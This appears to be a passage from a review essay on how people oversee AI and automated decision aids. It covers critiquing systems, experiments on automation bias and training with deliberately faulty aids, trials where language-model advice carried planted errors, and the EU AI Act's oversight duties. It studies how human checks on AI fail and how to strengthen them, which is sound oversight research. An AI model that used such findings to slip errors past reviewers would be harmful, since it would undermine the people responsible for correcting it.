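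Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to follow than a heatmap on an X-ray. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations on 308 people answering factual questions. People who saw an explanation relied more on the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. We would expect this if explanations persuade people without helping them judge the answer. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were not specialists, however, and a specialist might notice a false statement that they missed.

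*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and also found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, including the restaurant game study.

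Romeo and Conti's review reports that people trust automation too much when checking it is difficult, but also that putting more effort into checking makes people less complacent. These seemingly conflicting findings are compatible if the first is about how much work a check requires and the second is about how much work people actually do, because people skip checks that are too hard.

### When an explanation should help

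An explanation should help experts catch more of the system's errors if checking it takes less effort than solving the case again, and if the error is visible in it. If checking takes just as much effort, the expert may as well ignore the explanation and work alone. If the error isn't visible, even a careful reader will approve the wrong answer.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects people's reliance on it. An AI recommended an exit, and for some participants it also drew the route. Checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations on hard mazes, but it made little difference on easy ones, which they could solve almost as quickly as they could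 check the route. Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a wrong route has to cross a wall, which anyone can recognize.

Even a small effort seems to matter. The dissertation on expert system explanations found that having to press a single key to see an explanation could affect whether people looked at it. Doctors using MYCIN had to type a command for every step.

The steroid case meets both conditions. The doctor can compare one statement with the drug chart, and if the patient is taking steroids, the statement is plainly false. A weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms also meets them, as long as the explanation of the dose shows the weight. Sources help readers of a language model's answer in the same way, provided that opening the source is quicker than researching the question and the source contradicts the answer.

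Highlighting the part of an X-ray that a model used does not make its diagnosis easy to check. A clinician can see at a glance that the model used the lower left lung, but she still has to read that part of the image to know whether it shows pneumonia. When the highlighting falls outside the lungs, the error is easier to see, but only for someone who knows that a model can use irrelevant features and that highlighting can reveal this. Explanations often do not make checking easy in auditing either, a field Ye and Johnson chose because people cannot readily verify judgements in it.

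The effort needed to check an explanation also depends on the reader. An infectious-disease specialist can judge the explanation about tetracycline and teeth from memory, while a student would have to look it up. Explanations should therefore help experts detect errors more than they help novices, though the experiments described here do not establish this. Arnold's senior professionals read explanations as experts should, but the study measured how closely they followed the advice, not how well they detected errors. The gain Jabbour's clinicians got from the highlighted images was too small to distinguish from chance.

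Explanations are least useful when a rule is missing, as in Davis's demonstration with TEIRESIAS. A doctor who reads why MYCIN listed certain bacteria learns nothing about a bacterium that isn't in any of its rules.

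## Whether it helps if the expert decides first

A doctor who writes down the bacteria she thinks likely before she looks at MYCIN's list can quickly see if the program has left one of them out. Since the 1980s, several groups have built programs that wait for the user's answer before showing their own, and a few have tested how many errors this prevents.

### Four ways to arrange the work

Suppose that any of four kinds of bacteria could be causing a patient's infection, and that the program has no rule about the fourth.

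In most of the systems described so far, the expert sees the advice before forming a view. The doctor reads a list of three bacteria, sees that all three make sense, and may never think of the fourth. The pilots who received a poor route as soon as the case began were in the same position.

She could instead commit to an answer before the program displays its own, when she has seen only the patient and the test results. If she lists all four bacteria, the two lists will differ, and she has a reason to look again. The error still gets through if she also forgot the fourth, because the lists then agree and seem to confirm each other. It also gets through if she listed the fourth but crosses it off in deference to the program.

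A critiquing system, or critic, also takes the doctor's answer first, but comments on it instead of recommending one. A critic with no rule about the fourth organism won't comment on it, so the organism stays on the doctor's list if she included it, but she gets no warning if she forgot it.

The last arrangement, second reading, is used mostly for medical images. A doctor searches the whole image on her own, and then a tool marks suspicious areas, which may include some she missed. An abnormality goes unreported if both miss it, or if she dismisses a correct mark. She may also search less carefully the first time because she is relying on the tool.

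Deciding first works only if people form their own judgment before they see the program's answer. A busy doctor can enter a careless answer just to see the program's, and the specialists who graded MYCIN could turn the page before writing down their own treatment. People who do commit to an answer may then be reluctant to change it. In Berger and colleagues' data, people mostly kept their own answers even when the AI was right.

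### The first critics

Medical researchers developed critics partly because competent users often disagreed with the programs' advice. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, credits Perry Miller with bringing the idea to a wider audience in a 1986 book. ATTENDING, one of the best-known critics, dealt with anaesthesia. According to Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, it broke the user's plan into goals and subgoals, then evaluated them from the top down. The developers of ONCOCIN, the cancer treatment program, adapted that program in 1983 to critique the doctor's own plan. HELP, a hospital system, monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when a patient had a condition that made a treatment unsafe.

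ATTENDING was a comparative critic, a system that works out its own solution and comments on how the user's differs. This causes trouble when a problem has several good solutions. The specialists who graded MYCIN often disagreed, so a comparative critic built on any one specialist's views would have flagged many treatments that others accepted. Irandoust adds that such a critic can push users to make their work more like its own, which is also the problem with giving advice first.

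An analytical critic looks for particular faults in the user's answer and doesn't need a solution of its own. A spelling checker, for example, can find a misspelled word without being able to write a sentence. An analytical critic for prescriptions might check only for allergies and drugs that interact badly, and it would be useful even if it couldn't choose an antibiotic. Hagglund notes that builders can therefore put a critic into use while its knowledge is still incomplete, whereas a conventional expert system has to be nearly finished before anyone can use it.

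However, a critic that covers a subject thoroughly is usually harder to build than an adviser, because it must sensibly handle all the answers users might propose rather than reach one good answer. Irandoust also complains that writers on critics had not defined the kinds of work critics are unsuitable for. Critics had done well in design, where a kitchen planner can check a drawing against known rules, but some researchers doubted that they would do as well in medical diagnosis.

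### The blood-bank study

The best-known test of a critic was in a field between these two. Before a transfusion, laboratory technologists check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix a sample with a panel of test cells whose antigens, the surface markers that antibodies attack, are already known. According to Austin Community College's *Panel Case Studies*, a reaction with a cell shows that the patient has an antibody against one of that cell's antigens. The technologist then has to work out which antigen it is.

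In a simple example, a panel has four cells and two antigens, K and E. Cell 1 has both antigens, cell 2 has only K, cell 3 has only E, and cell 4 has neither. The patient's sample reacts only with cells 1 and 2. Cell 3 carries E and does not react, which rules out an antibody against E, so the patient has an antibody against K.

Without cell 3, an antibody against K still explains every reaction, but the patient could also have one against E, because the only remaining cell with E also has K. A technologist who stops at the first answer that fits could approve blood that will make the patient seriously ill. Real panels have more cells and many more antigens, so this kind of gap is easy to overlook. A critic can point out the gap when the technologist proposes her answer.

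Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic for this task on two groups of medical technologists. Both groups worked through the same four cases, one with the critic and the other with no decision support. The group with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate, and a difference that large would occur by chance fewer than five times in a million. They published the evaluation as a journal article, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, in 1999.

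The program's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the four cases. This case matters most here because it tests whether people can cope with the program's limitations. Guerlain and colleagues report a "trend" towards better performance with the critic on this case, but the result was not statistically significant. By contrast, they write, users of partly automated systems often fail to recover from the program's faulty reasoning.

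The contrast is plausible but rests on one case. The trend on that case is weak evidence that the critic helped there. It is somewhat better evidence that the critic did not do the kind of damage the flight planner did, although a small amount of harm could easily go unnoticed in a single case.

The control group also had no program, so the main experiment shows that a critic was better than no program but doesn't show whether it was better than an adviser. A more relevant pilot study with 32 certified technologists compared a critic with a version of the program that completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. That version led to a 29 percent increase in errors. This is the most direct evidence for having experts do the task themselves, but the alternative to the critic took over steps rather than recommending a final answer.

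### Why a critic can fail more safely, and what it costs

A critic that lacks a rule usually leaves the expert's answer unchanged, unlike an adviser. At worst, she does about as well as she would have without the program, as long as she worked as carefully as usual.

A critic with a faulty rule is more dangerous, because it can object to a correct answer. But the technologist has just worked through the panel herself. If the program tells her to rule out an antibody because one cell didn't react, she may remember that all the reactions were weak and realize that a weak antibody could have failed to react with that cell. Guerlain and colleagues make the general point that doing the task themselves gives users a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. Someone who had only read the program's conclusion would first have to reconstruct the analysis.

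A critic fails more safely but takes more time, because the expert has to do the whole job and then deal with the comments. It therefore cannot save labour the way XCON did. Some of this extra work is avoidable. Johan van der Lei's 1991 thesis showed that a program could generate useful comments from a patient's existing medical records, so the doctor does not have to type her plan into a separate system.

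Needless comments also take time, and they are hard to avoid when the expert is usually right. Suppose a technologist gets 50 of 1,000 panels wrong. A good critic comments on 40 of those 50 answers and, by mistake, on about 48 (5 percent) of the 950 correct ones. More than half of its comments are then needless, and she may start to dismiss them without reading them, including the 40 that would have prevented an error.

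Letting the expert decide when to call up the critic reduces interruptions, but designers who had this kind of critic often consulted it only when they thought they had finished. By then, fixing a mistake took a great deal of work. In a later study with the same design software, a critic that flagged problems as soon as it detected them worked better.

Experts may also resent being corrected. Irandoust reports a suggestion that criticism is easier to accept from a computer than from a colleague, because nobody else has to know about it. But the polygraph examiners do not seem to have found it easy to accept when an expert system immediately contradicted their judgements.

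The most serious risk is that users treat the absence of a comment as approval. A critiquing program that checks only for allergies and interactions won't flag a prescription for the wrong disease. If the doctor takes the lack of a comment to mean that her prescription is right, she may skip a check she would have made without the program, and so make omission errors like those of Skitka's students. A partial remedy is for the program to list the checks it ran, so that doctors don't mistake "no allergies or interactions found" for "correct".

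### Second reading of chest X-rays

A second reader is meant to catch what the first overlooked. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested this with 231 emergency department physicians in Türkiye. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can quickly become fatal. On an X-ray, a small one may show only as a very thin line.

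Each physician looked at 20 chest X-rays. Ten showed a pneumothorax, and five of those were subtle. The physicians first said whether they thought there was a pneumothorax. They then saw the same image with the output of a commercial AI program and said whether they would order a CT scan, which gives a much clearer picture.

In 339 readings of the subtle cases, the physicians first answered that there was no pneumothorax. After seeing the AI's mark, they ordered a scan in 211 of these readings (62 percent). Specialists benefited about as much as general practitioners. The AI increased the number of scans, mostly for patients who did have a pneumothorax, although Cırıl and colleagues had expected it to reduce the number.

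They also report that the share of subtle cases the physicians "captured" rose from 54.8 to 85.0 percent, but this overstates the gain. In another 183 readings, the physicians had said "not sure, I would order a CT." The first figure includes all of these as failures, although a scan would have revealed the pneumothorax. Counting them as captured raises the starting figure to 70.6 percent and reduces the gain from about 30 percentage points to about 14.

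The survey's wording raises further doubt. After seeing the AI's output, physicians had no option to say simply that the output had led them to order a scan, so those who had changed their minds had to choose something else. In 30 percent of all readings, the two answers contradicted each other. When the researchers excluded those readings, the increase in scans for subtle cases fell from 35 to 19 percentage points but remained statistically significant.

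No group took a second look without the AI, so some physicians might have changed their minds anyway. The AI was also correct on every image, including those it left unmarked. The results show that physicians often respond to a correct mark after missing a finding, but the study did not test how they respond to wrong output. A hospital would need to know, for example, how often a physician who had spotted a faint line would dismiss it because the AI had left the image unmarked.

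### Medical students and physicians with less automation

Some recent AI tools work much like critics. They let the user propose a diagnosis and show the evidence for and against it, instead of recommending one. In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), de Vries, Franke and Schrills tested whether such a tool suits experts better than novices. Eleven physicians and ten medical students used two simulated systems to diagnose and treat broken forearms in children, which doctors without specialist training often have to do. One system recommended and explained a single diagnosis and treatment, and the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas. Both gave some wrong output, based on a miscalculation of how far the broken bone had shifted.

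The experiment found no significant difference between physicians and students in how the change of system affected them on any of the six measures, which included accuracy, accuracy when the system was wrong, confidence and trust. With only 21 participants, it could have missed quite large differences.

de Vries and colleagues nevertheless suggest that students relied too heavily on the less automated system and physicians did not. When the system was wrong, the two groups' scores did differ by a moderate amount, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The direction of the difference is also uncertain. The description of the method implies that a positive number favours the system that recommended an answer, while the note under the results implies the opposite. The study is therefore no evidence either way on whether experts gain more than novices from working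 out their own answer.

### Hearing both sides

People who write down an answer before consulting an AI still have to decide which answer to believe. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks, can distort this decision. They may defend their own first answer or, if they expect the AI's answer to be right, look mainly for evidence that supports it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple ways of countering this bias in two experiments. Their wider aim was to find out how people could supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have.

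In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess and said how sure they were. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

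Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their first guess and 71 percent of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer. On the 192 questions that the model got wrong, they gave the right final answer 72 times, fewer than the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin.

In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer, so the participant had less to detect. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, or pieced the answer together from replies to several questions. Catching contradictions worked on GPT-3.5 but would not work on a model whose wrong answers were consistent.

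Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73 percent, compared with 69 percent without them). It did significantly improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Participants who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. That could mean the arguments made them warier of the model as well as better at judging it, although Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right.

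The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelance workers stated their initial view, read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the workers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about how to say "cry" in Lojban, for example, the list included the two words used in the possible translations.

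The lists did not help. Workers with the lists were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 67 people in the first round, the group with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. Yet experts had judged that at least one of GPT-4's suggestions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer whenever GPT-4's own answer was wrong. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even wrong ones.

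Everyone in these experiments gave a view before seeing the AI's answer, so the results do not show whether that step made any difference. Even with it, people with little knowledge of the subject did not outperform the AI. Someone whose guesses are right 55 percent of the time has little reason to trust them over a model that is right 75 percent of the time. A blood-bank technologist's first answer is far more reliable, and she can justify it cell by cell.

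Earlier researchers found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the chatbot doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as models improve.

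## What training improves error detection

A short course could not have taught Recchia's participants enough contract law or Lojban to judge a chatbot's answers. Professionals already know their field, so an employer who gives them a new program has to decide what else they need to learn.

Different kinds of training have had different effects in experiments, though real courses often mix them. A doctor who is about to use a program that recommends antibiotics could study more infectious disease. She could learn how the program reaches its answers, for example that it ignores any finding entered with a certainty of 0.2 or less. Someone could warn her that people tend to accept such advice without checking it, or she could practise on cases in which the advice is wrong.

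### Knowing the field

Some of the best evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation in which engineering students manage the air supply of a spacecraft. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, the student has to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid raises the alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. The student can check this diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appears only when clicked and disappears after ten seconds. The computer logs the clicks, so researchers have a record of the readings each student opened, a record that Skitka lacked for the students in her flight simulator.

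*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment with 56 students who had learned to find faults by hand in a four-and-a-half-hour session and had passed a test. Forty-two then worked with a version of an automated aid, and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

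The students who had the aid knew how to diagnose faults, and had diagnosed more than 80 percent correctly on their own before they received it. Practice may account for part of the gap, because by this point the unaided students had diagnosed 24 faults by hand and the others only six. But 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. They were apparently still doing the checks they had learned, but without paying much attention to the readings.

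More teaching about valves and gas flows would probably not have helped those 11 students. Senior professionals often resist wrong advice better than junior ones, but they have years of practice that a course can't supply.

### Knowing how the program works

Lehner and Zirk's 1987 experiment is the main early evidence for teaching people about the program itself. They found a large improvement in the joint performance of people and program. Some of that improvement may have come from people making better use of the program's correct advice, so we cannot tell from this result how many more errors they caught.

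Knowing a program's weaknesses could help users decide which answers to check when they don't have time to check them all. For example, a pilot who knew that a flight-planning program treated the weather forecast as certain would have a specific reason to doubt a route between two storms.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred, for example, to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and then look for points it had awarded wrongly. They also wanted to know more about what the AI could do, but the workshops did not test whether that knowledge would have helped them find more errors.

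Teaching people about a language model is harder than teaching them about a rule-based program. MYCIN's builders could say that it had no rules about replacing lost fluid. A language model's builders can describe general tendencies, such as inventing references, but cannot list the medical facts it gets wrong. A new version may also have different weaknesses, so the course would need frequent revision.

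### Warnings and reminders

Skitka tested warnings in a second experiment with the same flight simulator. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, forming 96 crews. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Each crew received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Others learned that they must check every instruction. A third group learned the same rule, and also learned that people rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

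| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of six | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Told that they must check, and taught about automation bias | 2.59 | 57% |

Skitka concluded that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors and that ordering them to check did not. The published averages and standard deviations support the first claim better than the second. With about 32 crews in each group, the gap between the top and bottom rows would occur by chance less than one time in 100, and the gap between the lower two rows about one time in seven. Explaining the bias may therefore have added little to the order to check.

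Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. This made no difference, perhaps because the word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike and so didn't show which ones to check. Having a second crew member made no difference either.

None of the training reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. To catch these events, crews had to scan the whole display constantly while steering, whereas checking an instruction only required looking at one gauge at a known moment. A few minutes of explanation may be enough to change how crews check instructions but not how they scan the display.

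Skitka reports no figures on how often each group ignored correct instructions. This omission probably matters little in the simulator, where participants could confirm a correct instruction by glancing at an infallible gauge. It matters much more when checking requires judgement, because a few extra rejections of correct answers can cancel the gain from catching more errors.

### Practice with a program that fails

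In an experiment published in 2008, the Berlin group that ran the AutoCAMS experiments had the aid give some of the 24 participants wrong diagnoses during training, and only told the others that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. In the test, 21 percent of the participants, about five people, still followed a wrong diagnosis. This number is too small to show whether the practice had reduced this kind of error.

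Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They trained 24 engineering students, later excluding one for not following the procedure, and told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The second group had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

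In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
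| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The results for the first missed fault show that a warning alone can achieve little. Everyone had been told that the aid might miss something, yet most of those who had never seen it happen failed to notice when it did. The percentages correspond to roughly eight out of ten people in one group and two out of 11 in the other, a large difference in a small sample.

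By the second missed fault the groups performed about equally well, because the students who had only been warned had now seen a failure too. The students who practiced could therefore have learned the same thing from one failure on the job, but in training the first failure hurts nobody.

Practising with missed alarms did not improve how the students handled diagnoses. The two groups checked diagnoses equally often during the first nine faults, before the aid had made any errors in the test. By the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, one group had experienced two missed alarms and the other four, but about three-quarters of each group still followed it.

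Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which trainees who had seen an aid give wrong diagnoses checked its later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the readings any more often while it was silent. The researchers had not planned that comparison. The finding was also unexpected, because Muir and Moray had reported in 1996 that distrust of one part of an automated system spreads to its other parts.

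Bahner and colleagues regard this separation as partly good, because an operator who learns that the alarm is unreliable has no reason to reject correct diagnoses. But the separation also means that trainers have to include each kind of failure they want people to catch.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. The students who checked more readings may also have been better in other ways. Still, a trainer with access to such logs could identify students who were opening few of the readings before the program made a mistake.

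### Whether the benefit lasts

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment was larger and gives the best evidence that practice can reduce commission errors. (*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, described the same experiment in 2010, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.) The participants were 88 engineering students who had all passed a test of finding faults by hand. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by another wrong one.

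| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Twenty percent of the students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 percent of those who had. A difference this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, according to an exact test.

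Nearly all of the difference comes from the top row. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the groups differed by one person, so the benefit may have faded by then. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with so few errors, an effect would have been hard to detect.

Other results from the experiment suggest that the effect of the early failure did not fade completely. Over the two hours, students who had seen the failure opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others. Their stated trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then gradually rose again, but they kept checking it. People's stated trust in a program may be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

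In the group's experiment with 56 students, opening the necessary readings did not always stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of these readings and five had opened them all. When the researchers stopped the simulation and questioned them, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

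### "Cannot be prevented"

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both problems and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. Manzey also worked on the experiments in which practice with failures helped, and in 2012 he and his colleagues wrote that such practice might be an effective countermeasure.

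Most of the conflict disappears if we take "prevented" literally, because no training described here eliminated the errors. If a program gave 50 wrong answers, the detection rates from Skitka's experiment imply that a user with ordinary training would catch 18 of them and one who had learned about automation bias would catch 28. That is a substantial gain, but the second user would still miss 22.

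The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits the Berlin results, because practice with a program that always works teaches people that checking is a waste of time. In the 88-person experiment, trust rose steadily among students who saw only correct diagnoses.

The evidence on instructions is mixed. According to the review, they cannot prevent automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment, students who had the problem explained to them made a third fewer commission errors. I would trust the smaller claim, that instructions can reduce these errors for a while in people who have just heard them, because Skitka's students began the test after a five-minute practice session and nobody tested them again a month later.

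All these experiments used students, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory studies must compress into hours a process that takes months or years at work. An operator who has seen thousands of correct diagnoses since the last training day may have gone back to old habits.

### Physicians trained to use language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 practising physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers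 had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

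These averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right only about 62 percent of the time on the other three, a drop of nearly 30 percentage points. The estimate is rough, since physicians who noticed one planted error may have become more suspicious of the rest of the advice.

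Physicians in the trial still missed some of the planted errors after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have been right on only 40 percent of the cases with planted errors, which would mean the course helped a great deal. They might also have been right on 62 percent, or more if learning to write good prompts had made the trained physicians more confident in the answers.

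Other recent trials have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians, all trained in AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 72 more, also already trained. That trial varied the display. The registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences describes the intervention as information about the model's usual accuracy and a coloured confidence signal for each case. This is a more promising reminder than the word "Verify", because the colour differs from case to case. The signal will help only if the model's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong.

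*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course that comes closer to giving students practice with AI failures. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot. A pilot like this can show that the exercise is workable.

A hospital could measure the effect of a course without much difficulty. It could divide its doctors at random, train half in the spring and half in the autumn, and test everyone in the summer on some cases with right advice and some with wrong advice.

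### A training session that the evidence would support

Suppose a hospital is about to introduce a program that marks fractures on X-rays, and has one afternoon to train its emergency doctors.

The doctors would first read a set of X-rays without the program. Anyone who can't find the fractures alone needs teaching in radiology before learning to check the program's advice, because vigilance won't help a doctor who can't recognize a fracture. The scores also give the trainer a baseline for judging how the doctors perform when the advice is wrong.

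The doctors would then hear a short talk on how the program works, which fractures it has missed in the hospital's own tests, and how omission errors differ from commission errors. Lehner and Zirk's experiment supports explaining how the program works, and Skitka's supports explaining the two kinds of error, but neither tested doctors. Doctors who hear that the program misses wrist fractures might look less carefully at hips, and none of the experiments described here tested for that.

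Practice would take up most of the afternoon. The doctors would read X-rays with the program at the speed of a normal shift, with phone calls and other interruptions, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. The program would be right most of the time, but it would leave a fracture unmarked on some images and mark healthy bone on others. The session would include both kinds of error because the Berlin students who practised with one kind gained no protection against the other. After each block of images, the doctors would learn what they had missed, as Bahner's students did.

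The trainer would also occasionally ask a doctor to describe the bone she had just accepted as normal. This is meant to address the problem of people looking at the evidence without taking it in. The Berlin researchers used such questions to diagnose the problem but did not test whether asking them during training would reduce it.

At the end of the session, each doctor would receive two scores, her detection rate and her false rejection rate. Planted errors have to be fairly common in a session this short. Bahner's aid missed a fifth of the faults in training, but a program in daily use might be wrong once in 50 images. Doctors who come to expect frequent errors may order unnecessary scans, and a high false rejection rate would be an early sign of this.

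The main uncertainties are how specific the learning is and how long it lasts. Students who practised with missed alarms got better at noticing them, but every fault came from the same small spacecraft. It is unclear whether practice with missed wrist fractures would help a doctor notice a missed hip fracture. The longest follow-up in these experiments was about two hours, so a hospital would have to retest its own doctors after a month or two to decide how often to repeat the session.

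### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law will require some training of this sort. The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that mark exams and screen job applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires people to oversee these systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

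Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that supply the systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 applies to the organizations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

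Including authority answers part of Woods's old complaint about users who are responsible for a decision but have no real power to overrule the machine. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They add that an organization has to appoint particular people to provide oversight, train them for the role, and give them a place in its structure.

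The Act is much less specific about what the training should contain. It sets no minimum detection rate, and the two articles do not require practice with wrong output. An employer could plausibly argue that a lecture on automation bias is enough, although in Skitka's experiment students who had been given an explanation of the bias still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's finding that a second crew member made no difference is weak evidence against this rule, because her pairs watched the same screen together, one of them was busy with multiplication problems, and only the other could press the buttons. Two people who each examine a match without knowing the other's answer are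 a better safeguard, provided they don't both defer to the system.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as exam marking and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

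## How the skill needed for checking is learned and lost

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but their competence can decline once they start the job. A doctor catches a wrong diagnosis because she has made many diagnoses herself. If a program makes most of the diagnoses, she gets less of the practice that taught her to judge its answers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe this loop in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) as "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Woods raised the same worry about expert systems two years later. Mitchell and colleagues add that the program may get worse too. Developers often train language models on people's feedback, so a person who approves wrong output may help teach the next version to repeat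 it.

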